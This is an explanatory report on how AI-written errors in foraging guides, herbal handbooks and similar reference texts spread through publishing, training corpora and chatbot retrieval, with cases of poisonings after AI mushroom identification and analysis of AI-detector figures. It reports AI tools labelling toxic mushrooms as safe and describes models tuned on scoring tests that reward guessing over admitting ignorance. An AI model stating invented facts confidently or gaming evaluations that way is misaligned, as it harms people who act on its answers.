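# Machine-generated errors in safety-critical reference texts and in later training data

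## How an error passes from one text to later models

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which also lets them write it. People now use them to produce foraging guides, herbal handbooks, encyclopedia entries and parts of medical papers. Some of these texts contain errors that can injure a reader who acts on them. Libraries and shops catalogue such texts, other writers cite them, chatbots quote them, and the companies that build language models collect them to train the next model. A new reader can then find the same error in a second or third source and mistake it for confirmation of the first.

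A safety-critical reference text is a guide, manual, handbook or paper that people consult before acting, where a mistake can injure or kill someone. Examples include a table of drug doses and instructions for wiring a house, but not a memoir with wrong dates.

### Why fluent text can be false

A model learns from a training corpus, the collection of text that its developers give it. During training, software compares the model's prediction with the words that actually come next in a passage, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those words slightly more probable. Over an enormous number of passages, the model learns spelling, grammar, tone and many facts. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. A plausible false statement produced by the model is a fabrication, which most researchers call a hallucination.

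In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples of wrong answers that have the same form as correct ones. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots, none of them searching the web, also gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each with a year, and every title and year was wrong.

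Their explanation turns on whether a fact follows a pattern. Spelling has rules, and models seldom misspell. Nothing about a person's name predicts a birthday, so a model that has never met the date has nothing to go on. Kalai and colleagues make this exact by comparing writing with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and false. They take a mixture of statements, half from the (true) training data and half picked at random from the plausible falsehoods, and treat the model as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above a threshold, one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. They then prove that

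rate of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their probability in the training data. It is usually small after the first stage of training. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each has 364 wrong dates and one right one. If the model sorts true dates from false ones no better than chance, the sorting error is one half, and nearly every date it writes will be wrong. By a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. The proof assumes a corpus without errors. Real corpora contain many, which should raise the rate.

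Developers refine the model afterwards, partly to reduce fabrication. But most of the tests they use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likens this to a multiple-choice exam, where even a wild guess has a better chance of scoring than a blank. A model tuned to do well on such tests will tend to supply a date even when it doesn't know the right one.

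The problem persists in models newer than those in these examples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, still found it in state-of-the-art systems, despite methods that reduce it, such as letting the model look things up. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, cautions that newer models have more safeguards, so findings from older models may overstate some of the newer ones' failings. How well the safeguards work varies with the model, the subject and the wording of the question.

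Like birthdays, many of the facts in a safety-critical reference text are stated in few other texts and can't be worked out from a rule. Errors in these facts can do harm, for example when the fact is how much of a particular root is safe for a child, or which of two similar plants a local name refers to. According to research summarised in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), false continuations can even become more probable than true ones when the correct fact is rare in the corpus or expressed inconsistently there. Expecting such errors in handbooks is an inference from the theory and needs checking against actual handbooks.

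### Why readers are badly placed to check

People consult a handbook because they do not know the answer, so they have little to check it against. Errors also tend to appear among accurate statements. In studies that Nan reviews, ChatGPT's answers on vaccines and COVID-19 were often well organised and close in tone to official health advice, but some contained factual mistakes, outdated guidance or unsupported claims. Lay users found the mixture hard to evaluate. Fabricated passages were often worded as confidently as the rest.

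Those studies concern chatbots. A printed book may well be worse in this respect, because its reader cannot ask it a follow-up question. The buyer of a handbook has to judge it by its title, author's name, technical vocabulary and tidy layout, all of which a language model can produce. Acting on the advice would test it, but people consult safety-critical texts so that they don't have to test the advice themselves. The usual remedy is to check a second source, which works as long as that source was not derived from the first.

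### The path in five steps

An error that starts in one machine-written text and ends in the output of another system has to pass through five steps.

1. A language model writes the error, typically among statements that are correct.
2. Someone publishes the text, as a book, a web page, a paper or an encyclopedia entry.
3. Catalogues, search engines or other authors take it up, which gives it more readers and an air of acceptance.
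4. A later system collects it, either for a training corpus or as the result of a search.
5. That system repeats the error to a user, who may publish it again.

A person with some knowledge of the subject can usually stop the error at the second step, and often at the third, by reading the text. The fourth step is mostly automatic. By then the text rarely shows that a program wrote it, unless the program added a watermark, a statistical pattern that other software can recognise.

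*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws together 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and peer review. It found good evidence that machine-written material, including references to works that do not exist, enters the published record, and that later systems reuse that record. Dolma, an open training corpus, contains tens of millions of scholarly papers, and its developers have documented its use in training a model called OLMo. However, nobody had traced a complete path in which one identified machine-assisted paper enters a known corpus, materially changes a named later model, and through that model alters a later paper or a decision about one.

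In any single case, finding a false sentence in a training corpus shows only that a model trained on that corpus could have learned it. It does not show that the model did learn it, or that the model ever repeats it to a user.

### Two routes into a chatbot's answer

The fourth step can happen in two ways, which differ in speed, in what leaves a trace and in what a correction can achieve.

In the training route, the text enters a corpus from which a model learns. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the page, while books and papers often come from ready-made collections. Software then removes duplicates so that repeated copies of a page are not counted separately, but rewritten versions of the same claim are harder to catch. A quality filter discards spam and garbled text. It usually relies on features of the writing, so a fluent false paragraph can easily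 pass. Training begins after these steps, and it takes months or years to get from publication to a model in public use. Correcting the page does not change the finished model, because the model contains no editable copy of it.

On the retrieval route, a chatbot searches when a user asks a question, finds the text and repeats or summarises it, even if the model never trained on it. Wang and colleagues describe one such system, OpenScholar, which fetches open-access papers to answer questions about the literature. An error can spread this way within days of publication, once a search engine has indexed the page. It can also disappear quickly after the page is removed and the search engine has updated its index.

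From the outside the two look alike, since the user sees a false sentence in either case. Several kinds of evidence help to separate them:

- Switching off search is the most direct test. If the error persists, live retrieval cannot be the cause.
- Dates can rule out training. A model cannot have learned a text that appeared after its developers stopped collecting data.
- A link in the answer points towards retrieval, though weakly, because a chatbot may attach a link to a sentence it would have produced anyway.
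- Removing or correcting the source should change a retrieved answer fairly soon, and leave a learned one as it was.
- Where developers publish the corpus, as with Dolma, anyone can search it for the error. Most commercial developers do not.

A third possible explanation is that the later model made up the same falsehood independently. This is quite likely for an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong dose that is a round number. An invented name or a bizarre phrase is better evidence that the error was passed on, since two models are unlikely to invent the same one independently.

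Chatbots can repeat a false claim even after an accurate article about it has been published online. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models gave false answers, some before Full Fact had written about the claims and some afterwards. This result alone does not show how the errors reached the models.

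### Circular citation before language models

In circular citation, a claim seems well supported because several sources repeat it, but they all trace back to the same unsupported text. The practice is much older than language models. A joke about a German politician is a useful example because the whole episode took place within a week and the people involved explained what they had done.

On Sunday 8 February 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became economy minister, an anonymous Wikipedia user added "Wilhelm" to Guttenberg's ten given names. According to The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*, the tabloid *Bild* printed the false name on its front page on Monday, and the news site Spiegel Online also published it. The prankster confessed on Tuesday. Spiegel Online later admitted that its writer had checked the name only against Wikipedia, although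 the news agency DPA had sent out the correct version.

Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) recounts that someone noticed the extra name and removed it from Wikipedia, and then someone else restored it, citing one of the press stories. For a while, Wikipedia and the newspapers each relied on the other for the name, and a careful reader who followed Wikipedia's footnote would have found a story from a national news outlet.

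Guttenberg's name was easy to correct because there were records of it and the culprit had confessed, but other inventions last longer. In *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark*, Walsh (2014) reports that in July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, made up "Brazilian aardvark" as another name for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia. The *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago repeated it. Nearly six years later the nickname was still in the entry, which now cited a 2010 article in the *Telegraph*. There is no official register of coati nicknames to check it against, and many facts in a herbal are no easier to check.

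### What may be new

Careless copying and publication without checking are not new. Reference books had errors long before computers, and authors have always been able to invent credentials. The speed is probably not new either, since people alone carried the "Wilhelm" error from a Wikipedia entry to a front page overnight.

Volume and cost are better candidates. In scholarly publishing, Wang and colleagues report studies that associate language model use with shorter research cycles and higher output, while validating evidence remains expensive. They caution that lower production costs do not by themselves prove that more papers are submitted. Similarly, someone would have to count handbooks to show that more are being published.

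Expert tone has also become easy to produce. Writing a convincing page of medical prose used to take either medical knowledge or a lot of effort to fake it, so readers could infer something about the author from the style. Nan describes generative systems as producing expert-styled text on demand and at scale, which blurs the line between professional and lay writing. The program that writes a handbook can also invent an author for it, with a degree and thirty years of fieldwork, and do the same for the next fifty titles.

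The last difference is who copies the error. Breves's nickname spread because journalists repeated it. A machine-written error can pass to a system that reads and writes without an editor, and that system may be descended from the one that made the error. Researchers have studied a general form of this problem, called model collapse, in which training on machine-written text makes a model worse and causes it to lose rare content. A single wrong dose can spread without this decline, and a model that repeats it may be excellent in every other respect.

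## Mushroom foraging guidebooks sold on Amazon

In late August 2023, the New York Mycological Society warned on X that Amazon and other shops were selling foraging guides written with AI. It urged people to buy only from known authors and foragers because "it can literally mean life or death". The society also shared a post calling the guides "the deadliest AI scam I've ever heard of" (Mollman, 2023, *Mycologists warn of ‘life or death’ consequences*). Users of a mycology forum on Reddit had spotted the books first.

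Reporters began covering the story within days and found good evidence that some of the authors did not exist. It was much harder to establish whether a language model wrote all the books, and whether any reader came to harm.

### Authors nobody could find

404 Media's *‘Life or Death’* describes a search through Amazon's foraging titles. Two of them, *The Ultimate Mushroom Books Field Guide Of The Southwest* and *Psilocybin Mushroom Book*, were credited to Edwin J. Smith. The only Edwin J. Smith the reporter could find was an emeritus professor of medicine on an Indiana University staff list more than ten years old. "Mageret Lawrence", the name on *Wild Mushroom Cookbook for Beginner*, had published 19 titles in two months. "Dr. Kimberly Thorpe" had 37 books on food and health, all from the previous several months. Her biography listed a doctorate, but the University of California, Davis,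 found no graduate of that name in its records. The nature writer Rebecca Lexa had noticed a "Jason Cones" with 26 books and no trace online apart from an Amazon author page.

The reporter also ran text from the books through ZeroGPT, which estimates whether AI wrote a passage but does not check whether the passage is true. ZeroGPT rated the descriptions of both Smith books more than 85% machine-written. The books' opening stories, each about a hobbyist, scored 94% and 100%.

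A few days later the *Guardian* got similar results when it sent four excerpts from a field guide and a cookbook to the AI-detection company Originality.ai, which scored all four at 100% (McPhee, *Mushroom Foragers Warned Against AI-Generated Guides*).

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. *Mushrooming Risk* (Claypool, 2024), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, notes that detector developers warn of false positives, in which the software flags human-written passages as machine-written. Scores can also be misreported. ZeroGPT estimated that a model had written 85% of the text, but Claypool gives the 85% as the likelihood that a model had written it.

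Claypool also bought one of the suspect books, the Rhode Island volume of a series from a publisher called Qarrar Press. The series covered every US state and credited no author, and Qarrar had released as many as 30 of the guides in a single day. Several customer reviews called them AI-generated. Claypool searched the web for phrases from the book and found that most of the text matched a website called *Healing Mushrooms*, which seems to exist mainly to send visitors to a supplement business. The introduction came from Wikipedia, and several pages came from a presentation that the mycologist Dennis Desjardin had prepared for a US Food and Drug Administration seminar in 2014. It remains unclear whether a language model played any part in making the book.

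Copying text from the web defeats the usual check against a second source, because a buyer who searched online for a sentence from the Rhode Island guide would find it there.

The best evidence about the 2023 books therefore comes from checking credentials and publication records. A doctorate that the university has no record of is a false credential, regardless of how an AI detector scores the text, and 37 books in several months is hard to explain without machine generation.

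### Smell, taste and a protected fungus

The *Guardian* also showed samples to Leon Frey, a field mycologist and foraging guide in Britain. Frey objected to a passage that gave "smell and taste" as identifying features, because it seemed to encourage readers to identify mushrooms by tasting them.

McPhee slightly overstates the case in adding that no experienced forager would ever do this. Claypool notes that experienced identifiers do sometimes taste a fragment and spit it out at once. They do so only after ruling out anything deadly, and in groups such as the brittlegills, where a mild or peppery taste helps distinguish species. Beginners cannot rule out deadly species on their own and need the book to help them do it.

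Taste gives no warning of the worst poisons. People who survive death caps, the species behind most fatal mushroom poisonings worldwide, often report that they were delicious. Nor does a short wait help. Death caps contain amatoxins, which damage the liver and kidneys, and Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues (2026), in *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, describe how slowly these act:

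1. For eight to ten hours on average, and in rare cases as long as 36, the person feels nothing.
2. Vomiting, stomach pain and watery diarrhoea follow for up to two days. A doctor who mistakes this for ordinary gastroenteritis may send the patient home.
3. The symptoms ease and the patient seems to recover, while the damage to the liver and kidneys gets worse.
4. Several organs begin to fail.

Swallowing a small piece of a mushroom and feeling fine an hour later does not show that the rest is safe to eat, because death cap poisoning takes longer than an hour to cause symptoms.

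Reporters singled out one other error in the same book, which listed lion's mane, a shaggy white fungus that grows on trees, as an edible species in the United Kingdom. Lion's mane is edible, but it is rare there and legally protected. A reader who followed the book could break the law and destroy part of a scarce population, though nobody would fall ill.

Lion's mane is more common in North America, where people pick it freely, so the entry may reflect American text applied to the wrong country, though this is a guess. Identification apps have made a similar mistake. Claypool describes an Australian study in which researchers tested three apps on photographs of 78 mushrooms. In some of the errors, an app mistook a toxic Australian species for an edible North American lookalike.

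Neither Frey's criticisms nor the samples that 404 Media printed include a poisonous species described as safe. The post that the society shared claimed that the books' identifications "will kill you", but the passage Mollman quotes gives no example. The danger that experts saw in the books was real, but it came mostly from what the books failed to teach beginners.

### Telling a death cap from an edible mushroom

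Elan Trybuch, the society's secretary, told 404 Media that foragers have to be able to tell a death cap from the edible wood mushroom, *Agaricus silvicola*. The printed quotation gives the death cap's Latin name as *Amanita bisporigera*, which is the eastern destroying angel, a deadly relative. The death cap is *Amanita phalloides*. The mix-up does no harm here, but it shows why a good guide gives both the Latin and common names.

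Such a guide treats identification as a series of checks, any of which can rule the edible species out.

| Check | Death cap | Wood mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Gills | White, and stay pale | Greyish pink when young, dark brown later |
| Spore print | White | Dark brown |
| Base of the stem | Swollen, inside a loose white sac that soil often hides | Swollen, with no sac |
| Cap | Usually greenish or yellowish, sometimes almost white | White to cream, yellowing with age or handling |
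| Smell | Faint at first, sickly sweet later | Aniseed |

The guide then has to explain how each check can go wrong. A young wood mushroom's gills can look white, so the forager lays the cap on paper for several hours and checks the colour of the spores that fall. Cutting the stem at ground level leaves the sac in the soil, so the forager has to dig up the whole mushroom. Both species have a ring around the stem, so the ring can't distinguish them. The sac isn't always conclusive, because the edible Caesar's amanita also has one. If any feature fails to match, the forager should leave the mushroom where it is. The table leaves out a lot, including the destroying angels, which are white all over, and nobody should rely on it to pick mushrooms.

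Other lookalike pairs need different checks. *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, includes an interview with the mushroom specialist Wang Shouxian about a deadly amanita and the white termite mushroom, a delicacy in China. The ring matters a great deal for this pair because only the amanita has one. The amanita also has a sac, while the termite mushroom's stem runs down into a long false root that connects to an insect nest.

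The accuracy of a species entry depends on a few words, such as "white", "brown" and "no ring". If a model swaps two of them, the sentence reads just as well. Newer models probably describe the death cap correctly because so many texts cover it. Errors are probably more common for local species and their regional lookalikes, which appear in few texts.

Generated text can also be true but useless. A sample page from the Southwest guide contains a warning that some mushrooms are highly toxic and advice to "only eat those that are safe", then turns to medicinal uses. Readers who bought the book to find out which mushrooms are safe cannot learn that from this advice.

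### What Amazon did

After 404 Media sent it links to the suspect titles, Amazon deleted three of them: the two Smith books and Lawrence's cookbook. Its spokesperson, Ashley Vanicek, said that publishers had to follow the content guidelines "regardless of how the content was created". So Amazon did not ban machine-written books, but it could remove one for breaking a rule, such as the one against misleading customers. Vanicek did not specify in the statement which rule these three had broken.

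In September 2023 Amazon limited each author or publisher to three new books a day. Under that limit, Qarrar Press would have needed ten days to publish its 30 guides. The limit still allows more than a thousand books a year, and it might not have affected "Kimberly Thorpe", who published 37 books over several months.

Amazon also began that month to require people who use its self-publishing service to declare any AI-generated text, images or translations. They did not have to declare AI help with editing their own work, and Amazon did not show the declarations to shoppers. The declarations could help Amazon decide which books to inspect, but they depend on honest answers from people who may have invented credentials such as a doctorate.

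Claypool argued that companies should tell the public whenever AI has produced informative content, including in books, and should be liable when people are harmed by relying on false information from AI products sold as sources of truth. Claypool also warned that, without a knowledgeable person in the process, little would stop search engines and the training data of later models from taking in material like the AI-generated mushroom pictures that an X account was posting in September 2023. The pictures were labeled with the names of edible species, but one supposed porcini looked more like a toxic amanita. The reporting on the guidebooks documents their sale but does not trace any of them into a training corpus.

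### The family in Britain

The best-known claim that a machine-written guide injured someone dates from August 2024. Krietzberg, in *Family poisoned after using AI-generated mushroom hunting book*, summarises a post by an anonymous Reddit user in Britain. The user said their family had fallen ill after following a beginners' guide from "a major online retailer". The user later found signs of a chatbot in the text, including a sentence that gave the morel season as "from August to the end of Summer", followed by an offer of further help. Morels mostly appear in spring. The guide's author could not be found online. The user would not name the retailer, which had removed the listing.

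In *AI Is Flooding the Internet with Bad Science About Mushrooms*, Mandrake and Haze add that the user had posted in a legal advice forum, that the user's wife and son had been in hospital, and that the shop had warned the user not to publish images of the book. Inquirer POP!'s *Family poisoned after using AI-generated foraging book bought online* gives a title for the book, *Mushrooms UK: A Guide to Harvesting Safe and Edible Mushrooms*, and some details about its author that came from a video maker.

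All three articles rely on one post. None identifies the mushroom, cites a hospital or a doctor, or quotes the passage that led the family to eat it. Bored Panda's *My Entire Family Was In Hospital* names the account, Virtual_Cellist_736, but the site had written to the poster and not received a reply when it published. Mandrake and Haze begin with what the user "claimed", but by the end of the same paragraph they treat the hospital stay as fact and infer the shop's motives from it. This coverage is a mild form of circular citation by people who were warning about unreliable information.

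The story may well be true. Chatbots tend to end answers with an offer of further help like this one, and a person seeking legal advice has reasons to stay anonymous. But even a sincere poster can be wrong about the cause. In 2019 Claypool ate some honey mushrooms, read about a deadly species that resembles them, became dizzy and called an ambulance. The mushrooms were not the deadly species, but Claypool had probably undercooked them, and panic caused the other symptoms.

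There may be other cases that nobody has noticed. American poison centres record about 7,400 mushroom poisonings a year, and a few that began with a bad book would not stand out. The deadly webcap can take one or two weeks to cause symptoms, by which time its toxin is no longer detectable, and a doctor may struggle to connect the illness with a mushroom, let alone with a guidebook. Beginners also make fatal mistakes without a bad book. Trybuch told 404 Media that members of the society had met people gathering destroying angels in a New York state park before there were any AI books.

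### Poisonings after identification from a photograph

Injuries are better documented among people who used an app or a chatbot to identify a mushroom than among readers of these guidebooks. In 2022 an Ohio man needed emergency treatment after eating deadly amanitas from his back yard that an app had identified as edible. He told a newspaper that he would not have picked them without the phone.

The most closely reported case of 2026 comes from China. According to *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026), an article in the Wuhan newspaper 长江日报, a family of three gathered wild mushrooms that looked like termite mushrooms. They checked them with an AI tool, which labelled them "non-toxic", then cooked and ate them. The mushrooms contained amatoxins. All three fell ill, and the nine-year-old son went into acute liver failure but recovered after eight days in hospital.

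*一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), from the *People's Daily* health service (人民日报健康客户端), gives the hospital's account of what is apparently the same case. On admission the child's blood tests showed only slight liver damage. Overnight one measure of that damage rose from 1.5 to 10 times the normal level, and it later passed 100 times. The parents had described themselves as experienced pickers who used the AI as an extra precaution.

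The accounts disagree on several points. In this second version, the AI only failed to flag the mushrooms as poisonous, rather than calling them safe. The headline describes a four-year-old girl, but the text describes a nine-year-old boy. The CCTV report places the family in Guizhou, hundreds of kilometres from Wuhan, possibly because a Guizhou broadcaster had republished the newspaper's story. The poisoning is well supported, since a named doctor at a named hospital discussed the treatment, but it is less certain what the AI told the parents.

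SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025) reports that a Japanese man in his seventies found what looked like shiitake or oyster mushrooms. He took them to a botanical garden, but the staff were unavailable, so he uploaded a photograph to an AI, which gave the same identification. *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes a user of the chatbot Doubao who ate a toxic mushroom despite the chatbot's explicit warnings and suffered acute kidney failure. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so it is little more than a lead to follow up.

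These cases show that people act on machine-generated advice about mushrooms, even when they mean to be careful, but not that a guidebook has poisoned anyone. Guidebooks also fail differently from AI identification tools. Experts told CCTV that these tools find labelled pictures similar to the user's photograph, then look up whether that species is toxic. With a book, the reader does the matching, so a wrong description does harm only if a real mushroom happens to fit it.

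In November 2026, French specialists raised the possibility of harm on a larger scale. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reports that the poison centre in Bordeaux recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in its region in October, compared with 74 a year earlier. Its head, Magali Labadie, wants foragers to stop relying on apps. ANSES, the French health and safety agency, advises against eating any mushroom identified by an app. Leduc also cites a 2026 study in *npj Science of Food* in which the best automated model misidentified almost 15% of mushrooms. In the Australian test that Claypool describes, the best app was wrong about half the time. The two tests used different pictures, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of progress. Neither figure shows how often the software called poisonous mushrooms edible.

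Leduc's headline attributes the surge to AI. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, writes more cautiously that the specialists "suspect" it. Caution seems right, because French figures vary widely from year to year. ANSES (2023) counted 1,923 cases in the second half of 2022, nearly all before ChatGPT's release at the end of November. ANSES's *Mushroom picking* (2025) reports 1,363 for the same months of 2024. Weather explains some of this variation. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Mushroom poisonings are up in France*, describes an earlier doubling of cases that experts attributed to rain.

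AI may also have changed who calls poison centres. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) describes thousands of people who, since the summer, have called French poison centres in alarm after a quick AI search. Someone with a mild stomach upset who would not have called before may now do so and be recorded as a case.

Poison centres could settle much of this by asking every caller how they had identified the mushroom and publishing the answers each year. If they also asked for the title of any book the caller had used, they might detect injuries from bad guidebooks that would otherwise look like ordinary mistakes.

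## Herbal remedy books, health handbooks and technical manuals

Herbal remedy books have been checked in larger numbers than the suspect foraging guides, which reporters found a few at a time. In October 2025 Originality.ai, which had scored the mushroom excerpts for the *Guardian*, published a scan of several hundred herbal paperbacks on Amazon. Its software flagged 82% as likely machine-written.

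Originality.ai sells AI-text detectors, and its article urges Amazon to require an AI check for every submitted book, so the company has a commercial interest in an alarming figure. The figure still holds up well as an estimate of how many of these books were written with a language model's help. There is much less evidence about how many of them could injure a reader.

### The count on Amazon

In *82% of Amazon “Herbal Remedies” Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written* (Fraiman, 2025), the company included only English-language paperbacks first published between 1 January and 30 September 2025, listed under "Herbal Remedies" on Amazon's US site, with an average rating of at least four stars. A single four-star review was enough to meet the rating requirement. This left 558 titles, at most a quarter of those published in the category in those months.

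The company scanned up to three pieces of text for each book: the preview pages (mostly introductions, first chapters and tables of contents), the sales description and the author's biography. It did not buy the books. The 82% seems to be based on the preview pages, with 455 books classified as machine-written and 103 as human-written. Counting any book with AI text in at least one of the three pieces raises the figure to 96%. Some of the difference must come from people who wrote their own book and let a chatbot write the blurb.

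Some of the smaller figures are inconsistent. Fraiman reports that 77% of titles used AI in all three pieces of text, but also that the detector flagged only 38% of the biographies, so the first figure should be no higher than 38%. Perhaps the 77% includes books with no biography long enough to scan.

In the list of key findings, Fraiman makes another slip that could mislead buyers, writing that 76% of the authors who had likely used AI published under nature-themed names, such as Rose, Fern or Sage. In the detailed results, 76% is the share of authors with such names who had likely used AI (134 of 177). That is no higher than the 82% for books overall, so such a name is hardly a warning sign in this category.

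The Week's *That herbal remedy book in Amazon wishlist is likely 'written by AI'* (2025) at one point applies the figure to "bestselling" herbal books, although Fraiman had selected books by star rating, not sales.

One of the flagged books, *The Natural Healing Handbook*, was the top seller in the category for most of the summer of 2025. The 85-page paperback was priced at $23.97, and its author was supposedly an Australian called Luna Filby. Fraiman found no trace of Filby outside the book, and no trace of the organisation Filby claimed to have founded or the four experts whose praise appeared on the sales page. The byline gave the name backwards, as "Filby Luna". The detector rated all the available text as machine-written with 100% confidence. By mid-October the book had 518 reviews averaging 4.7 stars, and Fraiman found only one reviewer who had guessed that AI wrote it.

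Fraiman states flatly that Filby does not exist. An author using a pen name might also leave no trace online, but that would not explain why four experts cannot be traced.

Other sellers use the names of real people, so a buyer who looks up the name will find a genuine expert. The Decoder's *Amazon is still struggling to stem the flood of AI-generated fake books* describes many titles that misuse the name of Eric Topol, an American cardiologist. Fraiman found three versions of one book that traded on the reputation of the English herbalist Simon Mills, all published under the name "Buddy Cronin" within a week of each other.

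### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some machine-written books, which lowers the count, and it flags some human-written ones, which raises it. The false positive rate is the share of human-written books that it wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine-written books that it catches. Together they determine what the detector reports:

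flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true share:

estimated true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

If the detector catches 97% of machine-written books and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, the estimate is (0.82 − 0.05) ÷ (0.97 − 0.05), or about 84%, slightly above the headline figure of 82%. With a false positive rate of 20%, the detector would be too unreliable for accusing an individual author, but the estimate would fall only to about 81%. It changes so little because false positives can come only from human-written books, and the category seems to contain few of them. If 81% of the 558 titles were machine-written, roughly 110 would be human-written, and the detector would wrongly flag about 22 of those.

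Independent tests suggest that the real error rates are lower than 20%. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages and on matching machine-written ones. On medium and long texts, Originality.ai wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human writing and missed about 2% or less of the AI writing. The researchers tuned each detector's threshold separately for each genre, which made these results look better than they would in ordinary use. Even with this tuning, RoBERTa, a free, open-source detector, did far worse, flagging between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

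Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on their default settings. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of 495 human passages (4%), and 16 of those 19 were fiction. It missed one of 297 passages that models had written from a short prompt, but 53 of 297 (18%) when the models had five samples of a real author's work to imitate.

| Error rates used | Detection rate | False positive rate | Estimated true share |
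|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, good detector | 97% | 5% | 84% |
| Assumed, weak detector | 97% | 20% | 81% |
| Measured in 2026, short prompts | Over 99% | 4% | 82% |
| Measured in 2026, imitated style | 82% | 4% | About 100% |
| Assumed, very bad detector | 97% | 67% | 50% |

An estimate of about 100% would mean that nearly every herbal book in the sample was machine-written, including the 103 that the detector did not flag. More likely, few publishers in this trade try to disguise the machine-written style. The true share could be as low as half only if the detector flagged two-thirds of human-written books, an error rate like RoBERTa's.

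The correction matters much more when the flagged share is small. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) scanned the full texts of self-published genre fiction, such as romance and fantasy, and found substantial AI text, meaning more than a quarter of the book, in 20% of them. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of human novels, the corrected figure would be only about 11%. The detector may be much better than that, but a reader would need to know its error rate before relying on the 20%, while a rough idea of the error rate is enough for the herbal books.

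Neither test used herbal books, and Epoch AI tested a different version of the detector from the one that scanned them. Human-written health marketing is full of stock phrases, so a detector might wrongly flag it as AI-written more often than it does blog posts. "Take control of your health" appeared 83 times in the sales descriptions, always in ones the detector had flagged. Copywriters used such language for decades, and models presumably learned the phrase from them, despite Fraiman's comment that "Real people just don't write this way". The perfect overlap doesn't confirm that the detector was right, because the same phrases were in the text it analyzed. The company could check by scanning herbal books from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and counting how many the detector flags.

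Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, did this for Amazon's e-books as a whole, using a rival detector, Pangram. They scanned previews of 48,193 titles, about a fifth of them from 2020 to 2022. The flagged share was close to zero for those years, so false positives must have been rare. It then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

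They also made an estimate that doesn't rely on a detector. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month before ChatGPT to more than 300,000 in late 2025. If AI accounts for all of that growth, about two-thirds of the new books in late 2025 were AI-generated, which is close to what Pangram found. Given these figures for Amazon as a whole, 82% in one part of it is believable. Health, fitness and dieting had the sixth-highest share of AI-generated books among Amazon's 30 categories between 2023 and 2025, and medical books had the eleventh-highest.

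The same data show that Amazon listed 1.6 times as many new health, fitness and dieting titles in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022. The ratio was 1.4 for medical books and 9.1 for travel books. Health publishing has grown, but much less than Amazon's overall totals suggest.

### How many people read them

Most machine-written books find few readers. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, books with detected AI text had six ratings on average, and the others had 82. The gap was much narrower among the herbal paperbacks, where flagged books averaged 22 reviews and the others 35, partly because Fraiman's selection left out books that nobody had rated. On those averages, the flagged books collected about 74% of the reviews in the herbal sample. Some of the reviews may be fake, so that share is only a rough guide to readership.

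Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI books made buyers slightly better off, by about 7% in 2025. They infer a book's quality from how many people use it. This is reasonable for a novel, since readers can tell whether they enjoyed it, but their method also counts a handbook with a wrong dose as a benefit if it sells.

Star ratings have the same limitation. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, all with three stars or fewer. The book that attracted the most suspicion, a guide to making money with ChatGPT, had an overall rating of 4.1 stars, although half of the critical reviews collected for it complained of AI authorship. It would have met the four-star minimum that Originality.ai used to limit its sample to "semi-serious titles".

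### What is wrong inside the books

AI detectors do not measure accuracy. They may flag sound advice that a herbalist wrote and then asked a chatbot to polish. Jabarian and Imas point out that detectors cannot yet tell at which stage of writing someone used AI. Fraiman did not count errors in the herbal books, so the evidence about their content consists of examples.

Some buyers have reported errors. One found that the instructions for a recipe for balancing blood sugar, on page 84 of *The Natural Healing Handbook*, used completely different ingredients from the recipe's ingredient list. Another complained of recipes without instructions. Buyers can spot mistakes like these because the page is inconsistent or incomplete, but a recipe that gave ten times the safe amount in both the list and the instructions would look correct.

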